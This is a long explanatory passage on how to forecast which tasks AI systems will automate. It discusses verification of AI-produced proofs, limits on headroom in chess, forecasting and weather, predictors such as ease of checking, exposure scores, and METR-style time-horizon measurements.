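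The strongest check so far is formalisation in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a logical gap, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, that the result is new and that it matters.

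Human readers have to check the rest, and they quickly found problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because specialists had barely begun reading.

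The model's proofs may be slow to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The model may have proved the theorem but failed to write a paper that other mathematicians can use, because the two tasks have different standards.

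The number of solved problems also combines different ways of exceeding people. A machine that tries 4,000 open problems will solve some that have had little attention simply because it tries so many, which is an advantage of speed and copies. Solving problems that many strong mathematicians have worked on seriously for a long time without success is clearer evidence of thinking better than the best people. The release includes claims of this kind, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science, and these are the ones most worth following as specialists check them.

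Judging how far a model has surpassed people also requires knowing where its ideas came from. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid motion. Mint reports that the model worked for 88 hours and that formalisation and verification took 17 hours. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age reports that OpenAI denies this. Completing an approach that people had already developed would still be a considerable feat, but it would be weaker evidence of how far the model could go alone.

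### What limits headroom

Machines may have enormous room to improve at mathematics, because there are always more theorems to prove, but they have almost none at draughts. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer worked out how either side can guarantee at least a draw from the starting position, so no opponent, however intelligent, can beat a program that plays this way. AI Impacts points out that programs could still get better at beating weak players, which is a different task from playing perfectly.

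Chess must also have a perfect way to play, because the number of possible positions is finite, but nobody knows what it is. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* predicts that the nature of the game itself will keep any chess engine from ever passing a rating of 4000. Draws are one plausible reason. If a perfect player won 10% of its games against today's best program and drew the rest, its expected score would be 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points.

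The top rating on the Swedish list rose by only 13 points between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, which fits this idea, although changes in hardware and testing also affect such lists. Banks already lists 16 programs above 4000 at Fischer random chess, so the prediction makes sense only for a particular pool and set of rules. Programs may have little left to gain over one another while remaining hundreds of points ahead of every human.

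Some tasks have a ceiling because the outcome is partly random. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term, which is 0.21 for an event with a true probability of 70%. A person who forecasts 65% has an expected score of 0.2125, so a perfect forecaster would improve on that person by little more than 1%. Similarly, Cepheus, a poker program its developers described as unbeatable at limit hold 'em, still loses individual hands because it cannot control the cards.

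Other problems have a definite answer that takes too much computation to find. Trying every possible 128-bit encryption key means up to 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A machine a million times as fast could search for a key only about 20 bits longer in the same time, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Greater intelligence would help enormously if it found a shortcut, and for most practical ciphers nobody has proved that none exists. But if there is no shortcut, greater intelligence would barely reduce the number of keys to try.

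Missing facts can also set the limit. Suppose our French supply contract sets the price in an appendix that everyone has lost. A better translator can notice the problem and perhaps infer a likely price from old invoices. But if the surviving records don't distinguish between two prices, no amount of thought will settle which one the parties agreed on unless someone finds the appendix.

A test can stop measuring progress while there is still room to improve at the task. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers found about 6% of ImageNet's labels to be wrong. It also describes an analysis of a 2016 system with an error rate of 3.3%, in which only 43% of the errors were the system's fault. In the others, the official label was wrong, referred to something inconspicuous in the picture, or meant much the same as the system's answer. When scores are near the maximum, a higher score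 may mean that a system has learned the test's quirks.

### Why better weather models bring smaller and smaller gains

Weather forecasting is limited because the atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states soon develop into very different weather. Forecasters never know the present state exactly, so even a perfect model would start from slightly wrong measurements, and the error would grow.

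Suppose that the error doubles every *d* days, that it starts at *e* and that the forecast becomes useless when it reaches *E*. The forecast then lasts

*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*)

days. If *d* is two days and the tolerable error is 32 times the starting error, the forecast is useful for ten days. Halving the starting error adds two days. Doubling the range to 20 days would require a starting error 32 times smaller, and 30 days would require one about a thousand times smaller. Each extra day costs as much, proportionally, as the one before, so huge improvements in measurement buy modest improvements in range.

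The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Each further improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less. If the first halving of the error added two days, and each later halving added half as much time as the one before, no number of halvings would add more than four days.

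A better model still helps, because existing models add their own errors and forecasts can also become cheaper or more local. But most of the possible improvement over a person looking at the sky came from instruments and computers that forecasters already have. Machines may therefore have little room to improve on people with good tools, even though they can far outperform people without them.

### Are people already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

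The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about human affairs in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think chess is a poor guide to most real-world work because few tasks are so constrained by human limitations that a machine can far outperform people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. They believe much of the remaining error in both cases is unavoidable.

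The best evidence that machines can go well past skilled people concerns persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. An advantage that large is hard to reconcile with any general claim that skilled people are close to the limit of persuasion.

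Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though, is only about getting people to act against their own interest. In their essay, they had already discounted an earlier experiment in which people could give up a small bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The same objection applies here. A donor loses money but may be glad to have given it, whereas someone who hands a password to a fraudster usually isn't. People lose even less when a debate changes their view.

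This reply preserves the prediction as they worded it but makes it harder to test, since researchers cannot ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves. It also leaves the claim with less support, because if a machine finds better arguments for donating than a professional can, it may well find better arguments for a bad investment. But people are more suspicious when they have more to lose, and once they suspect a trick, more eloquence may not help. The donation result makes confidence about a human ceiling hard to defend, but it does not measure how people respond when the stakes are high.

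Forecasting results up to 2025 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction better. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, compared AI systems with professional forecasters in the second quarter of 2025, and the professionals clearly won. That summer, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of hundreds of other entrants. Eighth place suggests expert-level performance, but a superhuman forecaster would consistently beat the best people. The Cup also covers many subjects besides politics, so it tests a broader skill than the one Narayanan and Kapoor named.

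These results are old for this field. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% that same summer and close to 100% a year later. Forecasting ability could also have risen a great deal over that time, but measuring it through tournaments is slow because the events have to happen first.

Small advantages are also hard to detect. In the earlier example, a perfect forecaster says 70% and a good one says 65%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.0025 per question, but luck typically moves the difference on a single question by about 0.046. The perfect forecaster would need roughly 1,300 independent questions of this kind for its lead to reach twice the standard error. If people are near the limit, a tournament with a few hundred questions could easily fail to show the advantage of a machine that had reached it.

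No one knows where the limit on forecasting accuracy is. Forecasters cannot look up the true probability of an election result afterwards, and an event that seems random to a person with public polls may be fairly predictable to a machine that can also read every local newspaper. A machine that beat the best teams by a wide margin would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but one that only matched them could have reached the same limit or could still need improvement.

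If a government office's team forecasts 50 events a month, a machine that is only as accurate could forecast 50,000, including many that nobody would have paid a person to consider.

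## Which features of a task make it likely to be automated early?

Machines may take a long time to reach the accepted standard even on a task with large headroom. Programs took decades longer to cross the human range in chess, where headroom was enormous, than in labelling photographs. The third step of the forecasting argument is that features of tasks make the order in which they are automated at least partly predictable. Researchers have proposed several such features, but these often lead to conflicting predictions for the same task.

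### Old skills and unspoken knowledge

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He gave an evolutionary explanation for this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so brains do both very well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and it may feel hard because people are bad at it, in which case a machine may not need much ability to do better. The skills that have been under selection longest should then be the hardest to program.

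Skills that evolved long ago, such as handling objects, tend to be automated later than recent ones such as chess. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but a person had to move its pieces. Recognising objects is a counterexample, since it is among the oldest animal abilities and yet was automated quickly once neural networks had enough labelled photographs. The internet holds billions of pictures but very few records of how hard a hand grips a wet glass, so some of the delay in robotics may come from missing data rather than from the age of the skill.

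The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face without being able to list the measurements that distinguish it. Such unstated knowledge was a serious obstacle to automation when programmers had to write every rule by hand. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s the best predictor of automation was whether someone could specify the task exactly, as with typing and bookkeeping.

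Learning from examples weakens Polanyi's obstacle, because the programmer no longer has to state the rule. *Machine Learning Will Change Jobs* (Spice, 2017) describes programs that learned to detect skin cancer from more than 130,000 labelled pictures, and reports that one did so better than a dermatologist. But this works only if the examples capture the unspoken knowledge. A label on a picture records the dermatologist's conclusion, whereas a letting agent who senses that a tenant is about to back out usually leaves no record of the signs they noticed.

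### The 2017 criteria

In an article in *Science*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed 21 criteria for whether a task suits machine learning. According to Spice's account of the article, suitable tasks come with plenty of data, require quick decisions based on that data, and need no dexterity or mobility. It also helps if the work is already online. Tasks are less suitable if they depend on long chains of reasoning, varied background knowledge or common sense, or if the user needs a detailed explanation of the decision.

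Detecting credit card fraud fits these criteria very well, since a program can learn from hundreds of millions of past transactions. Mathematical proof fits them badly because it consists of long chains of reasoning, but it is now one of the areas where machines have advanced furthest. The criteria suited the methods of 2017, when most systems learned to match inputs to labels, and such criteria can go out of date as methods change. Reinforcement learning and pre-training have since made long reasoning and broad background knowledge much less of an obstacle.

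Plentiful data is also a less reliable sign of early automation than it seems. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because it could generate its own by playing itself. Share price data is abundant, but a pattern in it tends to disappear once traders act on it.

### Ease of checking

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He lists five properties that make checking useful for training:

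- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

A task is more likely to be automated early if proposed solutions can be tested quickly. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by proposing many candidates and keeping the best. A new diet is at the other extreme because it is quick to suggest but takes years to test.

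In November 2025, Karpathy proposed judging tasks by how far a machine can practise them. To practise, the machine must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic score for each. He expects machines to improve quickly on such tasks, possibly beyond the best experts, and more slowly on tasks that combine context, common sense and knowledge of the world.

Quick feedback matters because each round of training builds on the one before. If a program can check all the attempts in a round in one second, a thousand rounds need about 17 minutes of checking. If the check is a two-year diet trial, a thousand rounds take 2,000 years, however many volunteers take part. Training on old records can sometimes avoid the wait, as with weather models trained on decades of past weather. But quick feedback isn't enough by itself. Walking was very hard to automate even though a robot can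 detect a fall immediately.

Wei supports his law by noting that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he also says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare against. "Proportional" is also figurative, since nobody has measured both quantities.

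Some easily checked problems also remain unsolved. Factoring a very large number, for example, may be far beyond any existing machine. Wei's law allows for this by covering only tasks that are possible to solve, but one can then explain away any failure by saying that the task was not yet possible.

Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* gives a simpler counterexample. It reports Karpathy's complaint that models can excel at coding and still give the wrong answer when asked whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is easy to check, since the car has to get there too. But a model can be trained only on exercises that somebody has built, and perhaps nobody had built one like this.

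Language models became good at drafting letters and translating mostly by imitating text, with no automatic check of whether a letter was good. Karpathy considers imitation a weaker method, but developers can also train models on work that no program can score exactly.

### Why checking matters twice

Ease of checking matters both in training, where checks provide the score, and when someone uses the output. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes these cases. A programming task may come with its own tests, so the user can check the solution immediately. In competition mathematics, the training problems have known answers, but a user with a new problem has no answer to check against.

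Suppose that a task takes a person *t* minutes and that a machine gets it right with probability *p*. A person spends *c* minutes checking the result and does the whole task again if it is wrong. The expected human time is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*t*

which is less than *t* only if *c* is less than *pt*. For an hour-long task and a machine that is right 80% of the time, a three-minute check reduces the human time to 15 minutes. If checking takes as long as doing the work, which Wei says is true of some data-processing programs, the total is 72 minutes and the customer would do better without the machine.

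An automatic check saves even more because it can reject a bad result and trigger another attempt. If each attempt fails one time in five, and failures are independent, five attempts will all fail only about once in 3,000 times. In practice the gain is smaller because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons.

People can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, and Wei's examples are an answer key and a thorough set of software tests. However, automatic checks rarely cover everything the user cares about. Alperen Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. Karpathy's list of things that machines can optimise includes the time people spend watching videos, which is easy to measure but does not show whether they were glad they watched.

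Tolerance for error matters most when checking the results takes a lot of work. A film recommender can be wrong half the time and still be useful, because viewers can pick something else. Payroll arithmetic allows almost no error, but computers took it over decades ago because programmers could specify it exactly. Low tolerance for error therefore delays automation mainly when a system has learned the task from examples and nobody can be sure what it will do.

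A task is also more likely to be automated early if its instructions contain everything needed to do it. A machine can prove a lemma from its statement and the relevant definitions, but a lawyer drafting a contract may need to know what the client promised in conversation. Missing context is less of a problem when it is in files the machine can search. Some tasks, such as folding a shirt, are hard for machines even though their instructions leave little out.

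### How exposure scores work

Exposure scores combine many of these considerations into one judgement about each task. The time-saving measure described earlier comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Their raters put each task or activity into one of three groups:

- E0: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: the model alone can cut the time by at least half at equal quality, meaning that the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped.
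- E2: the model alone is not enough, but software built on it could achieve the same saving.

The raters were the researchers, people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and the language model GPT-4. An occupation's lowest score counts only its E1 tasks, its middle score adds half of its E2 tasks, and its highest score adds all of them. If six of a translator's 17 tasks are E1, eight are E2 and three are E0, and all tasks have equal weight, the three scores are 35%, 59% and 82%. Across all the tasks in O*NET, the human ratings averaged 15%, 31% and 47%. Much of the reported exposure therefore depends on software that raters imagined someone building.

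Humans and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1. But humans rated about 15% of tasks E1 and GPT-4 about 14%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time if each had assigned ratings at random at those rates. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22. These figures imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 rating to only about a third of the tasks that humans rated E1. Agreement was better on the broader scores.

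These scores measure how far a task overlaps with what raters believe models can do, not whether models succeed at it, since no model attempted the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues report that, in their trial labelling, the 50% threshold corresponded closely to whether a model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. That brings the measure closer to automation, but it is still a judgement. They also warn that their raters came from a narrow range of occupations and often did not know which occupation an activity belonged to.

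Exposure scores also depend on which models the raters have in mind. In 2023, occupations that relied heavily on science and critical thinking scored lower than those that relied on writing and programming. A rater who had seen recent proofs by machines might well score scientific work differently.

### Matching models to work through mental capabilities

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (August 2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking workers what their work requires and separately measuring what models can do. They used 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demands each of 18 mental capabilities, such as planning and working memory. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed too much. They merged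 the other 16 into eight, because questions that demand one capability often demand others.

Six models from Google and OpenAI then answered the questions. The researchers estimated each model's level *c* on each capability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their statistical model, the chance of a right answer depends on how far the AI model's levels exceed the question's demands, with the smallest margins counting most.

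Separately, 410 employees each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they picked five essential capabilities and divided 100 points among them, as if equipping a robot helper. These points became weights *w*, and the suitability of a model for an activity is

log *S* = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>*c*<sub>k</sub>

which is a weighted average of the model's capability levels. Averaged over the six models, the level was 5.59 for remembering facts, 4.02 for language and 0.29 for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. An activity that drew equally on facts and language would score about 4.8, and one that drew equally on language and object permanence about 2.2.

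The low figure for object permanence fits Moravec's paradox, since babies acquire this understanding in their first year. The high figure for social cognition, 4.08, fits less well, because reading other people's intentions is also an evolutionarily old skill. But these tests were mostly written, and Prunty and colleagues warn that a model can pass such tests by matching patterns in its training data.

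The overall ranking includes these activities:

| Rank of 18 | Activity | Average suitability (log *S*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administration | 3.47 | 3.24–3.71 |
| 2 | Researching | 3.31 | 3.07–3.55 |
| 3 | Communicating | 3.24 | 3.01–3.46 |
| 5 | Building rapport | 3.18 | 2.93–3.42 |
| 8 | Checking | 2.94 | 2.70–3.17 |
| 11 | Coding | 2.76 | 2.52–2.99 |
| 12 | Problem solving | 2.72 | 2.49–2.95 |
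| 18 | Using physical tools | 2.43 | 2.19–2.67 |

The top and bottom of this list differ clearly, but much of the order between them is uncertain. The interval for administration overlaps with those of the next six activities. The choice of model also affects scores more than the choice of activity does. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six models, scored between about 4.1 and 4.6 on every activity, so even its lowest score was well above the average for administration.

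Some results depend heavily on who described the work. When the weights come from staff in customer service, marketing and human resources, using physical tools scores 3.76, higher than anything in the overall ranking, though probably few of these people use tools much. The coding weights came from only about 20 respondents.

Coding ranks in the lower half even though models are good at it. Prunty and colleagues suggest that people need planning and procedural memory to write programs, while models may succeed in another way. Workers may also overlook capabilities they use without noticing, which is Polanyi's point. The researchers describe the scores as comparative, not as probabilities of success. They never had the models attempt the activities, so a score of 2.43 for physical tools does not mean that a language model can use them.

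### Four tasks compared

The disagreements are easier to see with particular tasks. Consider these four:

- A mathematician wants a proof of a stated lemma, and accepts any valid one.
- An accountant has to match a month of bank payments to a company's ledger and explain every difference.
- An agent negotiates an office lease, and the tenant wants terms as good as a competent agent would get.
- A cleaner prepares a hotel room for the next guest, and a supervisor has to pass it.

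In the table below, 2 means that a predictor points to early automation, 1 that it is mixed and 0 that it points to late automation. Most of the scores are rough judgements. The exposure row applies the 2023 rubric to the models of that time, with 2 for E1, 1 for E2 and 0 for E0. The last row uses the nearest activity in Prunty and colleagues' ranking (problem solving, checking, communicating and using physical tools) and gives 2 to the top six activities, 1 to the middle six and 0 to the bottom six.

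| Predictor | Lemma | Accounts | Lease | Hotel room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill is recent in evolution (Moravec) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People can state the rules (Polanyi) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 criteria | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plentiful data | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick feedback | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tolerance of error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-contained instructions | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Easy to check in training | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
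| Easy to check in use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Exposure score, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive profile, 2026 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The predictors conflict most on the lemma. Its long reasoning counts against it under the 2017 criteria, and a rater in 2023 would probably have called it unexposed, but it does very well on data, feedback and checking. Recent results in mathematics favour those last three predictors. A single gap ruins a proof, but this matters less when a program such as Lean can find the gap.

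Ease of checking should be assessed separately for using a system and for training it. A supervisor can inspect a cleaned hotel room in two minutes, and a missed towel is a minor mistake. In training, though, someone has to make the room dirty again before every attempt, and each attempt may take half an hour. Simulated rooms would help if what a robot learned in them also worked with real sheets.

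Nearly every predictor points to late automation for negotiating the lease. The exception is the cognitive profile, which measures the ability to communicate rather than the quality of the deal. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that the profile may be accurate about communication. But the tenant sees only the terms the agent obtained, not the ones a better agent would have obtained, so there is no good way to check the quality of the deal in either training or use.

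Reconciling accounts has all of these features to at least a moderate degree. Settled books from past months can provide known correct answers, and a program can confirm that the new totals balance. But the totals don't show whether two mistakes have cancelled out, or why someone paid a supplier twice in March. A machine might match 98% of the payments and leave the accountant with the few that need a phone call.

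The column totals, led by the accounts with 15 points and the lemma with 14, mean little because several rows overlap and a high score on one feature may not make up for a zero on another. For example, a hotel room is easy to inspect, but that does not help a robot that cannot tuck in a sheet.

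## Which tasks can current systems complete without help?

A task's length might also predict when machines will automate it. A translation system has more chances to make a mistake in a 100-clause contract than in a ten-clause one. If success falls steeply with length, researchers could forecast much of the order in which tasks will be automated by timing people at work. They can now test this with three large data sets, which cover software problems, written answers to workplace requests and freelance projects. The effect of length differs among the three.

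### Why errors might add up

The reasoning in the earlier contract example applies to any task in which every step has to go right, and it implies that longer tasks are harder. A machine that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, the chance of success is again about 37% for 100 steps, but about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

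On this view, small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible. A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

The calculation assumes that every mistake is final, which is often false. A programmer who sees a program crash can fix the faulty line. Suppose a machine makes a mistake on one step in 100 but corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. With a perfect check after every step, the machine could repeat each failed step until it passed, so a longer task would take more time but be no less likely to succeed.

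Steps also differ in how much depends on them. A client may accept a market report with one weak paragraph, but a wrong load calculation at the start of a bridge design invalidates all the later work that relies on it. Success rates should therefore fall steeply with task length only when later steps depend on earlier ones and mistakes go unnoticed.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can complete is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, though it may spend only minutes on each.

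No existing test was easy enough for the oldest language models and hard enough for the newest, so METR combined three. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, they range from 66 one-step software tasks, which take people between one and 30 seconds, to problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Human working time puts all of them on one scale. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

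log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β log<sub>10</sub> *T*

Here *T* is the time a human takes to do the task and *p* is the model's chance of success. The left-hand side, the log-odds, is zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the 50% horizon is the value of *T* at which the curve crosses zero. The slope β shows how much harder longer tasks are.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) estimated β at −1.08 from METR's original data. At that slope, a tenfold increase in task length lowers a 60% success rate to 34%. Leaving out the shortest tasks hardly changed the slope, giving −0.99. This fall is steep but much gentler than in a chain without correction, where the same increase would lower 60% to 0.6%. If the estimate combines strong and weak models in one curve, each model's own curve is probably steeper.

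METR's estimates of time horizons have grown from four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The estimates for older models seem fairly stable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

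The recent values are much less certain. Lee reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest in the set. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

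GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for this result and reports that the task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The result comes from measurements that METR updated on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated task set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

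These second-hand figures fit the earlier ones. At that doubling rate, 12 hours in February would become about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. But the interval for Opus 4.6 already included 40 hours, so those two values alone hardly establish that the later model can handle longer tasks.

METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. When it asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can complete a week-long programming task and still fail at a much shorter task that has no definite answer.

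Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from ordinary work. A program can score all of the tasks, none involve other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake. The last difference matters most for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If real work is less forgiving, the decline may be steeper than in METR's data.

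Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. His criticism applies more to that forecast than to progress on the tasks. Errors in timing people cannot explain the 180-fold rise from four minutes to 12 hours.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for most customers to automate a task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, reports that METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, an early-2026 model, a task length of four hours at an 80% success rate. Naam estimates the equivalent figure for real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google.

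### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

Mertens and colleagues tested a much wider range of work. They began with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of a person's time. Their results therefore cover only the 63% of tasks that already looked suitable for language models.

The researchers had GPT-5 write realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in no more than 700 words. For each example, a person with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated answers from five models, without being told that they came from AI. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would view it. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it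 matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

The analysis covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. In the opinion of someone who knows the work, a score of 7 comes close to automation as defined here. The comparison is with an average worker rather than the best one, so a score of 9 does not mean superhuman performance.

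Success fell only slightly with task length. The estimated slope was −0.27 in log-odds per tenfold increase in length, a quarter of the slope in METR's data. At a success rate of 60%, the log-odds are log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A tenfold increase in length lowers them to about 0.14, which is a success rate of 53%. The table applies each slope to a machine that completes 60% of tasks of some starting length.

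| Length of task | Chain of steps, no correction | METR's tasks (β = −1.08) | Text-based workplace tasks (β = −0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times as long | 0.6% | 34% | 53% |
| 100 times as long | practically 0% | 15% | 47% |

Mertens and colleagues describe two patterns that such slopes can imply. In "crashing waves", success falls steeply with task length, so a modest improvement takes a narrow band of longer tasks from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. In "rising tides", the curve is fairly flat, so an improvement raises success a little on short and long tasks alike. They conclude that their tasks follow the "rising tides" pattern. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every length. Larger models had their greatest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

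The researchers also connect the slope to the chain argument. They assume that the number of steps that depend on one another grows in proportion to *T*<sup>γ</sup>, and that the number a model can complete before its first fatal mistake varies between tasks, with a spread σ on a logarithmic scale. The slope is then −γ/σ. It could be shallow because longer tasks add few dependent steps (small γ), or because the number of steps a model can complete varies so much between tasks (large σ) that length makes little difference.

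### Why do the two slopes differ?

Errors in estimating how long the tasks take could explain the difference, since random errors make a curve look flatter. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. For example, a rater would have to estimate two hours for a task that really takes either 11 hours or 22 minutes. They consider errors that large implausible, though smaller ones could explain part of the difference.

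They think a more likely reason is that METR's software and research problems have more definite answers than ordinary work does. Subject matter alone cannot explain the gap, because their own tasks from computing and mathematical occupations had a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the overall figure. METR's 2025 comparison of horizons across domains does not answer the question, because it did not report the shapes of the curves.

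The form of the test may matter more. A manager might take 25 hours to write a staffing plan, mostly collecting figures and talking to colleagues. If the prompt already includes the figures and the colleagues' views, the model only has to write the plan. A rater who still counts all 25 hours makes the model's task look much longer than it was. This would flatten the curve, and it could easily affect many of the longest tasks, since each had to fit into a short description and a 700-word answer. The word limit could also have steepened the curve by making long tasks harder to answer well, although 84% of answers were under 600 words.

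Grading differs too. A single bug can make a program fail an automatic test, but someone reading a plan may not notice a wrong figure. If longer work contains more hidden errors, readers will miss more of them, and success will seem to depend less on length than it does. The shallow slope is good evidence about which written answers experienced workers would accept on reading them, but weaker evidence about which would still look acceptable a month later.

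Success rates varied by occupation, from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The second figure covers only the written part of such work, such as instructions for a repair, and not the physical work.

### How a small gain becomes a fast doubling

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This figure can't be directly compared with METR's 3.6 months as a measure of speed, because success rates fall more slowly with task length in Mertens and colleagues' data, so each doubling reflects a much smaller improvement in success rate.

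With a slope of −0.27, doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.08, or about two percentage points when success is near 60%. A model that improves by two points can therefore match the old success rate on tasks twice as long. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%. That gain means the task length at which the models succeeded 60% of the time doubled 5.4 times in 15 months, from 1.5 hours to about 65 hours.

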